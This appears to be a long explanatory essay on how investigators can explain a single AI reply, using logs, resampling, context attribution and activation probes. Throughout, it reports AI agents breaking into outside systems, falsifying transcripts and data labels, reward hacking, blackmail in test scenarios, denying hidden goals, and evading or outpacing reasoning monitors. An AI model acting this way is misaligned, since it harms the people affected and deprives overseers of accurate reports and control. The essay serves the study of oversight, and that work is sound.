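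Anthropic began a project on "provable inference" in 2026 to tie each output to a specific set of weights. The 19 October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype on the company's production service that checks that outputs come from those weights. While building it, Anthropic started signing all of its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company now prefers the term "inference verification" because several methods besides formal proof can provide the assurance it wants. The update describes internal checks and does not offer outsiders a way to verify a signature.

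A genuine log can also be incomplete, since a company could sign every conversation and then hand over only some of them. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this for a whole computing cluster by requiring the operator to show an outside party, using records the operator cannot alter, that the machines ran only what was declared. The weights need a similar record. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers deposit a cryptographic commitment for every saved version of a model, and for the software around it, with an independent body. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but investigators could later use it to check whether the model they were examining was the original.

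### An investigation with only text

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much such a team can learn from text and what it cannot learn that way.

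The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript had been only one million tokens long, the activations for all of them, from a model of the size worked out above, would have filled about 1.7 petabytes.

Agents successfully falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 percent. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The false entries misstated what an agent's commands had done, but METR reports that the transcripts included all the output the agents saw. Replaying those tokens could therefore still recover what the model computed, even though the transcript was wrong about what had happened on the computer. Signing the tokens or checking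 the weights would not have corrected the false entries.

Most transcripts also had small gaps. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

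A replay was not possible in any case, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR's report does not describe anyone reading activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the report's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. He reports the same result for OpenAI's account of the incident.

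The agents' messages and reasoning supported a detailed account of their aims. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The text left other questions open, such as why the agents showed concern that the scorer would read their actions but seemingly not that it might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have picked this up in training, or from a paper about the evaluation, but is not sure. How training had produced the behaviour was outside the agreed scope. Activations might have shown whether a representation of the scorer was active when an agent chose to join in, but they would not have explained how training produced the behaviour.

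A complete log does not help much if nobody can read it reliably. The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, using agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

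### Who can do this work?

Developers have the best access because they hold the weights, the hidden prompts and the unencrypted reasoning, and they can search on a larger scale than anyone else. After its own incidents in 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, found that it had missed some, and widened the search to roughly 481 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was also resampling its models and inspecting their internal states. But a developer can lose this advantage if it puts a model out of its own researchers' reach, as OpenAI did.

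Outside investigators' access depends on the terms they negotiate. METR could ask OpenAI for more data, and OpenAI twice invited METR back to examine larger sets, but METR could not search the company's systems directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited how many passages of raw reasoning METR could print. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support deeper access for outside evaluators.

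Outsiders might not need to hold the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing services, describes an arrangement in which the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test into a sealed environment on a server. The server runs the agreed computation and releases only the results. In principle, the test could be a replay that measures one internal state at turn 61. The auditor would have to decide in advance what to measure, which is awkward because one finding in an investigation usually suggests the next question.

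Anyone with the hardware can replay a conversation on a model whose weights are public. Henry gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone come to 5.6 terabytes. For closed models, he suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. This may show what information was available in the conversation, but the smaller model's internal states are weak evidence about the model that gave the answer.

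A person with only a chat window can save the visible text, ask again, and perhaps edit an earlier message to see whether the answer changes. They usually cannot see the system prompt or the token probabilities, and the service may have switched to a newer model since the original reply. They may help most by saving the conversation promptly and reporting it to someone with better access.

That raises a question of privacy, because the user may have told the model about their health, their employer or a friend. Activations from the conversation would need the same protection as the text, since they carry much of its content. Developers can study usage in bulk without exposing individuals. For example, Anthropic used what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis on about 400,000 coding sessions. But totals and averages cannot explain why a user got a particular answer. Anthropic's *Confidential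 Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for stronger protection, which keep data unreadable except on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. As such protection improves, investigating a single reply will depend more on whether the user is willing to share the log.

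## What can be learned from the conversation log alone?

If the user shares the log of the business-plan conversation, an investigator can start without recomputing any activations. They can read any reasoning the model wrote before its reply at turn 61 and ask the model to explain that reply. If the same model is still available, they can also change parts of the log and see whether the answer changes. These steps take less effort than working with activations, and many of them don't require access to the weights.

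### Reading the written reasoning

A chain of thought written just before the reply is the obvious place to start. It might contain a sentence like "the user has given up a job for this, so I should be encouraging". That sentence may well have influenced the reply, but something the model never wrote down may also have influenced it.

To measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint is the likely reason, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

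Newer models are not always easier to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra carries out a task and a second model, the monitor, reads its reasoning and answers a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint changed the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the model cheated on a coding problem. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to brevity, since Astra more often writes little or nothing before it acts.

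When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in some tests and remained in others. In one test on health questions, the planted material shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of that material. At turn 61, the equivalent would be sensible reasoning about market size and pricing that never mentions the user's lost job. Astra's final answers in the health test acknowledged the planted material more often than Sol's did, so an investigator should also look for reasons in the reply.

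A model's wording can also make its reasoning hard to interpret. On coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Some errors came from the monitor. It wrongly flagged Sol as suspicious in cases where Sol's reasoning mentioned a hack that Sol had tried and then undone. In another test, the monitor missed the user's permission because it came in a later turn that the monitor had no access to.

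Models are also getting better at controlling what they write while reasoning. OpenAI gave its models problems to solve and an instruction to follow in their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. In one example, Astra had to name the official whom people called the "masked man on the white horse", but was told to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and then it gave the correct answer. As with "2 + 2 = 4", the model must have found the answer inside the network, and its reasoning doesn't show how.

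However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about answers the model could not have reached without it, such as the solution to a long proof. It should be less informative about a response like calling a business plan ready, which takes no reasoning at all. The range of tasks that need no written reasoning is also growing, since Astra can do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing.

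Long conversations may make matters worse if the model has already done something wrong. The online notes *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describe a test in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue a task whose earlier steps had compromised some research on a small scale. The later version of the model kept trying to compromise the research in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases, its outputs were also much more likely to conflict with its written reasoning.

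*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an automated audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly an internal sense of being tested was connected to what the model did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. In the audit, 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Such awareness can be present without appearing in the reasoning, so a search of the text could miss some of these cases. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

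The same difficulty arises when the reasoning does mention a possible cause. OpenAI used a monitor to find cases where Astra wrote about how it would be graded and then seemed to act on that. The company notes that this judgement is "necessarily not causal", because it depends on interpreting the text. If the model wrote at turn 61 that it wanted to be encouraging, the investigator still wouldn't know whether it would have called the plan ready without that sentence.

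### Asking the model afterwards

The user could ask at turn 62, "Why did you say that?" The model would then work out a reason from scratch using the log, whereas a person would answer partly from memory. If the software has dropped the model's reasoning from turn 61 by then, the model has to explain its reply without that reasoning.

At turn 62, the model has access to slightly more than the words of the conversation, because the keys and values from turn 61 could in principle carry information about why it replied as it did. But they do not include the final layer's output, so the model can at best estimate how probable "ready" was. It is also unclear why ordinary training would teach a model to report what its earlier activations contained, since the people who rate its explanations cannot see those activations.

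A simple check is to give the log to a different model and ask it why the assistant called the plan ready. If both models mention the clear market and the committed founder, the explanation can probably be inferred from the text alone.

Some evidence suggests that models can do better than this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In another experiment, closer to the situation at turn 62, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he had also added the matching concept to the activations before that point,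 the model more often said it had meant the word. Its answers therefore depended at least partly on its earlier activations, but it also made up reasons for having used the word.

Training can improve such reports. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a model to collect correct answers to questions about its workings, then trained models to give those answers. In one task, the trained model saw a quiz question that included the line "Hint: B" and had to predict whether the original model's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Other questions asked what a certain direction in the activations responded to, or what would happen if the researchers replaced an activation.

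The researchers tested whether a model has an advantage over other models in explaining itself. They trained several models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A second copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, up from 40 before this training, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two Llama models' activations. They found signs of the same advantage on the other two kinds of question.

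This result gives only limited support for asking a chat model about itself. Close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B explained it about as well as its own copy did, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from self-knowledge. The copy also had extra training that the model it explains did not, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. An investigator with access to the model can also remove the hint and see whether the answer changes, which is slower for thousands of questions but more reliable for a single one.

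A follow-up answer may also be false for the same reason as the original reply. The Astra system card describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When a human asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

Follow-up questions are most useful when the answers can be tested. The investigator can ask the model what change to the conversation would have led to a different answer, rather than why it called the plan ready. If the model replies that it would have objected to the forecast had the user asked for a strict review, the investigator can add that request to turn 61 and check whether the new response objects.

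### Editing the log and drawing again

Resampling measures the influence of a passage directly. The procedure is as follows:

1. Define the response to be explained and its alternative, for example "calls the plan ready" and "does not".
2. Choose a passage and write a replacement for it.
3. Draw many replies from the original log and many from the edited one, with the same settings.
4. Have a person or another model sort all the replies without knowing which log they came from.
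5. Subtract one response rate from the other.

If the model calls the plan ready in a share $\hat p_1$ of $n$ replies with the passage and a share $\hat p_0$ of $n$ replies without it, the estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1) + \hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}}$$

The rates assumed earlier were 70 percent with the model's praise in the log and 40 percent with neutral comments in its place, so the effect is 30 percentage points. With 100 replies from each log, the standard error is 6.7 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43 points. With only 20 replies from each, the interval would run from about 1 to 59 points, which is too wide to be of much use. With 1,000 from each, it would narrow to between 26 and 34 points.

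An investigator who tests all sixty earlier turns this way should expect about three to pass the usual 95 percent test even if none had any effect. It therefore makes sense to use the first round to find candidate turns, then retest those few with newly sampled replies.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an edit of this kind on Astra, and the system card summarises the results. The institute gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 15. Reading Astra's reasoning would not have produced this estimate.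 In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time and still often went beyond them.

A similar edit could be tried on the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually online. Removing that statement and resampling would show how much it contributed to Claude's behavior.

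Rare responses are harder to study by sampling. Astra falsified labels in 0.17 percent of runs in Apollo's test, so a researcher who sampled only 100 runs would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo needed thousands of runs to establish that the behaviour vanished when the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and it found no cases in 20,000. If the service reveals token probabilities, an investigator studying a single rare reply can skip the sampling and compute the probability of the exact words in the log before and after an edit.

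#### Where to restart

The restart point affects what the experiment measures. Suppose the investigator edits turn 48, where the user mentioned quitting a job, and then redraws only turn 61. Turns 49 to 60 stay as they were, including any praise that turn 48 prompted. If the rate of "ready" hardly changes, turn 48 may still have been decisive, because it could have influenced the response through the wording of those later turns.

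To include that influence, the investigator has to restart the conversation at turn 48 and rerun it from there. Another language model usually writes the user's side, and the user it simulates may be more or less stubborn than the real one was.

To rerun an agent's turn, the investigator must also supply tool results. For the Astra system card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's logs, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and regenerated that turn with both Astra and Sol. A language model produced the tool results, using a reconstructed copy of the files. To test how realistic the reruns were, OpenAI asked Sol to tell the original from the rerun. For Astra, Sol picked the rerun 42.6 percent of the time; perfect imitation would have given 50 percent. The reruns may still have changed how the model behaved. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6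 percent of them, compared with 0.76 percent in the original logs, but those logs came from a mix of models.

#### What edits do to the model

An edited log is also text that the model might never have produced, and the model may detect the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how models react to edits to their reasoning. They took problems that nine open models had all solved and cut each model's reasoning off at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through. Most of their edits altered only the last step before the cut. Some inserted a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, and others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the edited reasoning eight times, which produced almost three million continuations across the whole study.

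The models usually reached the correct answer anyway. Larger models recovered more reliably than smaller ones, and early edits did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", and recovering from some kinds of noise more than tripled the length of the reasoning. But when another model paraphrased all the reasoning so far, the original model expressed less doubt, wrote less and made more mistakes, although the content was the same.

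An edited log can be misread whether or not the answer changes. If the investigator inserts a false claim and the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on that part of the text but noticed the error. If the answer changes, the cause may be the new wording rather than the new content. A useful control is to reword the passage without changing its meaning and generate a third set of replies.

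*Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, recommends having the model write the replacement. The investigator resamples a sentence until the model produces a version with the desired property, so the text remains something the model would say. In the paper's experiments, sentences inserted by hand had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampled ones. In the business-plan conversation, the investigator could resample turn 20 until the model gives a cautious assessment, then continue from there. This method doesn't work for the user's turns, because the model did not write them.

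### Which sentence of the reasoning mattered?

The same technique works within a single chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues resampled each sentence of a model's reasoning many times and let the model continue to a final answer each time. They kept the cases where the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared the final answers in those cases with the answers that followed the original sentence.

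In one of their examples, the question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first takes a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. The model then suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which leads it to the correct answer, 19. Redrawing shows that this suggestion is the turning point, since most continuations drawn from before it end in 20. The calculations that follow take up more of the text but make less difference, because once the model has suggested the conversion, it nearly always carries it out correctly. More generally, the researchers found that sentences about planning, doubt or backtracking tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

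*Thought Branches* applies this to a test scenario in which a model acting as a company's email agent has material it could use to blackmail an executive and learns that it will be replaced. Models that chose blackmail often wrote about preserving themselves. Redrawing those sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail, so they may not reveal its motive.

Removing a sentence can also seem to have little effect only because the model soon writes it again, so the researchers kept redrawing whenever similar content came back later in the reasoning. Some planning statements returned repeatedly, and keeping them out had a large effect. The self-preservation result is therefore evidence against that motive as the model expressed it in words. An internal tendency that shaped every sentence a little would be much harder to remove by redrawing a few of them.

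The researchers found something like this with hints that changed the answer but were never mentioned in the reasoning. Such a hint had nudged many sentences slightly in its direction, and when they removed it partway through, the reasoning already written still carried its influence. An investigator could not point to any single sentence in such a case.

### Scoring every passage at once

Resampling every turn of a long log requires generating many replies. Context attribution methods are designed to score all the passages with less computation. The simplest score is the change in output when one passage is removed. Li and colleagues write it as $d(M(x),\, M(x \setminus \tilde x))$, where $M(x)$ is the model's output for the whole input $x$, $M(x \setminus \tilde x)$ is its output without the passage $\tilde x$, and $d$ measures the difference between them.

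Removing one passage at a time fails when passages repeat each other. If the model praised the plan at turns 20 and 35, and either instance was enough to produce "ready", the model would still say "ready" with either one removed, so both would score zero.

*ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, deletes random combinations instead. The method divides the context into $d$ passages, such as sentences or turns, and makes a few dozen versions in which each passage has an even chance of being left out. For each version, the model computes the probability $p$ of the original reply, without generating any new text. A regression then looks for weights that predict $p$ from the passages present:

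$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if passage $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the passage's score. A score of 1.2 means that including the passage multiplies the odds of the reply by about 3.3. The method fits the scores with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. If only a few passages matter, it can therefore work with fewer versions than there are passages.

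In the example with two instances of praise, each would now get a positive score, because half of the versions without one also lack the other. But the scores would be much the same if both were needed to produce the reply. Suppose, for simplicity, that a measure of the reply is 1 when enough praise is present to produce it and 0 otherwise. A linear fit gives each instance a weight of 0.5 whether either is sufficient or both are necessary. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to delete the instances one at a time and then together.

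The scores also depend on the exact wording of the reply. A passage might raise the probability of "the plan is ready" only because it contains the word "ready", even though the model would have approved the plan in other words without that passage. It helps to replace the left side of the equation with the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies, one calling the plan ready and one asking the user to fix the forecast first.

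When a log has 100,000 tokens, processing each altered version takes a lot of compute, and a conversation with half of its turns missing may no longer make sense. *TracLLM* (2025) reduces the number of passages to test by scoring large blocks of text first, keeping the most influential and dividing those further. *The Why Behind the Action* similarly narrows the search to a few of an agent's steps before examining sentences. Either approach can miss a passage if its block seems unimportant, for instance because another block contains the same information.

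#### Why not just look at attention?

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a reply depended on, and reading them requires access to the model's internals. The value vector of a heavily weighted token may contain little useful information, and later layers may not use what the head adds, or may cancel it. Many heads also put much of their weight on the first token of the sequence, whatever the conversation is about.

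After the first layer, the vector at a token already contains information from earlier tokens, so an attention head at turn 61 might attend strongly to a full stop at turn 60 and pick up information from turn 48. Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using older and smaller networks, that very different attention patterns could often give nearly the same prediction.

Attention weights can still be useful once deletion experiments have shown which heads to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues use such experiments to learn how well each head's attention predicts the effect of deleting a passage. They can then score the passages in a new context from its attention weights, without deleting anything. The scores are less reliable when the new conversation differs from the ones used for training, so an investigator would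 want to confirm the highest-scoring passages by editing them.

### Which internal state?

Suppose these methods agree that the sentence about the user's job at turn 48 made "ready" more likely. The investigator can then change the sentence to say that a business partner, rather than the user, quit a job. The company still looks like a serious venture, but the user has less to lose. If the effect disappears, the model was probably responding to the user's situation rather than to the signs of commitment.

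Each new wording brings its own complications, though. Mentioning a business partner might make the company look better staffed, which could itself affect the answer. Asking for a harsh review might make the model more critical because it no longer expects agreement to be welcome, or because even a model playing a cheerleader follows instructions. Careful wording can rule out some of these possibilities. But if two internal states lead to the same replies to every version the investigator tries, the replies can't distinguish them, and the investigator has to examine the activations.

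## What can a probe say about the model's state at the response?

A probe is the simplest tool for examining activations. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's activations. At turn 61 of the business-plan conversation, one probe could predict whether the user wants agreement. Another could test whether the model called the plan ready while its activations represented that statement as false.

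### Building a linear probe

To build a probe for "the user wants agreement", an investigator collects a few hundred conversations in which the user plainly wants agreement, and as many in which the user wants frank criticism. The labels are 1 and 0. The investigator runs the model on each conversation and saves one activation, such as the vector at layer 40 for the last token before the reply. The probe turns this vector, $h$, into a number between 0 and 1:

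$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single number. If $h$ had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and $b = -1$, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and $p$ would be about 0.82. The probe is called linear because the score depends only on how far $h$ extends along the direction of $w$.

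Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the following sum as small as possible, where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to this sum. The method is called logistic regression. A simpler method avoids the search by subtracting the average activation of the examples labelled 0 from the average of those labelled 1 and using the difference as $w$. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests both kinds of probe on deception.

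An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit accidents of its training examples. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure accuracy on examples kept out of training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had only 784 examples, with 2,048 numbers in each activation. It first reduced each activation to its 16 main directions of variation, because plain logistic regression would have overfitted badly.

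The number $p$ reflects the training examples, half of which had the property, so it is not the probability that this user wanted agreement. Investigators therefore usually treat $p$ as a score and use separate data to choose a threshold, such as the value that only 1 percent of ordinary replies exceed.

The layer also has to be chosen on data separate from the data used to evaluate the probe. Trying every layer and reporting the best one makes a probe look better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by selecting the layer using only the training examples.

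The choice of token matters more for explaining a response. The activation at the last token before the reply can reflect only what the model has read, while activations within the reply also reflect the words the model has just written. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes for unspoken awareness of being tested. The best position was the header just before the model began to reason, where the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deeper into the reasoning, AUROC fell close to 0.5 on two benchmarks.

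Some deception probes use the activation at a token that was never in the conversation. The investigator adds a question such as "Did you lie?" and a yes or no answer to the end of the log, then takes the activation at that answer. This can make the signal clearer, but like any answer at turn 62, the activation comes from processing the finished reply rather than from writing it.

### From token scores to one score

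A reply has many tokens, and each one gets its own score, $s_j = w \cdot h_j + b$. The investigator can take the mean, take the maximum, or let a learned vector $q$ decide how much each token counts:

$$s = \sum_j a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}$$

This is the attention-weighted version. The weights $a_j$ add up to one, as they do in the model's own attention heads, and a probe can have several heads too.

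Both the mean and the maximum of a probe's token scores can fail on long texts. Suppose ten tokens in a 5,000-token response score 8 and the rest score −2. The mean is −1.98, almost the same as without the ten tokens. The maximum is 8, so it catches them. But if 1 percent of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold, a 5,000-token response will contain about 50 false alarms, and the maximum will exceed the threshold in nearly every response. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent of responses would require a threshold that only about one ordinary token in 500,000 exceeds, if tokens were independent. They are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and false alarms tend to cluster, but the threshold would still have to be far stricter than one that 1 percent of ordinary tokens exceed.

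Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this trade-off. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code. These are some of their results:

| Way of combining tokens | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
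| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted mean over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean and moving-average probes are the same kind of linear probe and differ only in how they combine tokens, yet the mean probe misses nearly everything and the moving-average probe misses very little. The ten-token window did best overall because it can respond to a short passage without reacting to every stray token.

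A small mistake in setting the threshold can also change the results substantially. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which averages token scores over a reply. The released code pooled the token scores from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the value that 1 percent of them exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues instead set the threshold using each reply's average score, the share of deceptive replies that the probe caught in one test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. One possible reason is that short replies with high averages contribute few tokens to the pool, so they have little effect on the threshold.

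### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of replies that have some bad property and 1 percent of those that don't. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 replies will include 100 bad ones, and the probe will flag 80 of them. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are right, or about 7 percent:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.074$$

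If half of the replies were bad, the same calculation with the same probe would give about 99 percent. The probe is 80 times as likely to flag a bad reply as a good one, so a flag multiplies the investigator's starting odds that the reply is bad by 80.

A company that scans all its traffic starts with very low odds that any given prompt is an attack, which is why Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds. Someone investigating turn 61 already knows that the model approved a flawed forecast after sixty turns of praise, so starting from even odds might be reasonable. But those starting odds have to be based on evidence other than the probe's result. If the investigator found turn 61 only because a probe flagged it during a scan of millions of conversations, the 7 percent figure is closer to the truth.

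The ratio of 80 also holds only for replies like the ones used to measure it. If the probe gives false alarms on 20 percent of long, friendly conversations instead of 1 percent, a flag multiplies the odds by just four, which raises an even chance to 80 percent. With the original rates, a low score lowers an even chance only to about 17 percent.

### Probes for cheating, lying and spotting tests

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for an internal sign of reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task through a shortcut without doing what was asked. Goodfire built probes from the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples, then tested them on agents. Three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) hacked the reward in 50 to 96 percent of runs on three common benchmarks. The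 company reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model reading the agents' reasoning missed.

When hacking is this common, most of a probe's flags will be right even if the probe is mediocre. If 96 percent of runs involve hacking, a program that flagged every run would be right 96 percent of the time. An investigator therefore needs to know how often the probe flags honest runs, but these benchmarks contain few of them.

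To check what the direction meant, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages with the highest scores. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a neural network that hid information in an image for later use. Neither resembles the short code examples, which suggests that the direction responds to more than a style of programming. But both passages describe cheating, so an honest agent that had just read a warning against cheating might also score high. The investigator should therefore include honest runs with such warnings among the controls.

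*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deception probes, looks for statements that a model believes to be false, which avoids having to define an intention to deceive. Its dataset has 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all of which settle the facts within the text or concern well-known facts. In a typical example, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear probes to a small transformer that combines activations from many layers and tokens.

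They then tried the probes on software agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At thresholds that gave false alarms on 1 percent of harmless steps, one probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

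Another of their experiments comes closer to explaining a single reply. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which denial was false. One probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At its usual threshold, it flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones. Activations can therefore carry information about a reply that is missing from the transcript.

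Probes are not always needed to get this information. The same study calculated how likely each model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question, which requires token probabilities but no probe. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method did about as well as the best kind of probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

The probes' results also depended on the role the model was playing. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2 percent of the same denials when it described the user as being on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might "believe" it has no hidden goal. If the model at turn 61 had taken on a cheerleader role,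 its activations might likewise show no sign that it was saying something false, even though the same model would criticise the forecast in a new conversation.

Earlier probes had done much worse on models with hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, and kept only examples where the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but 0.52 on the trained ones. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary replies was in the wrong place for the trained models.

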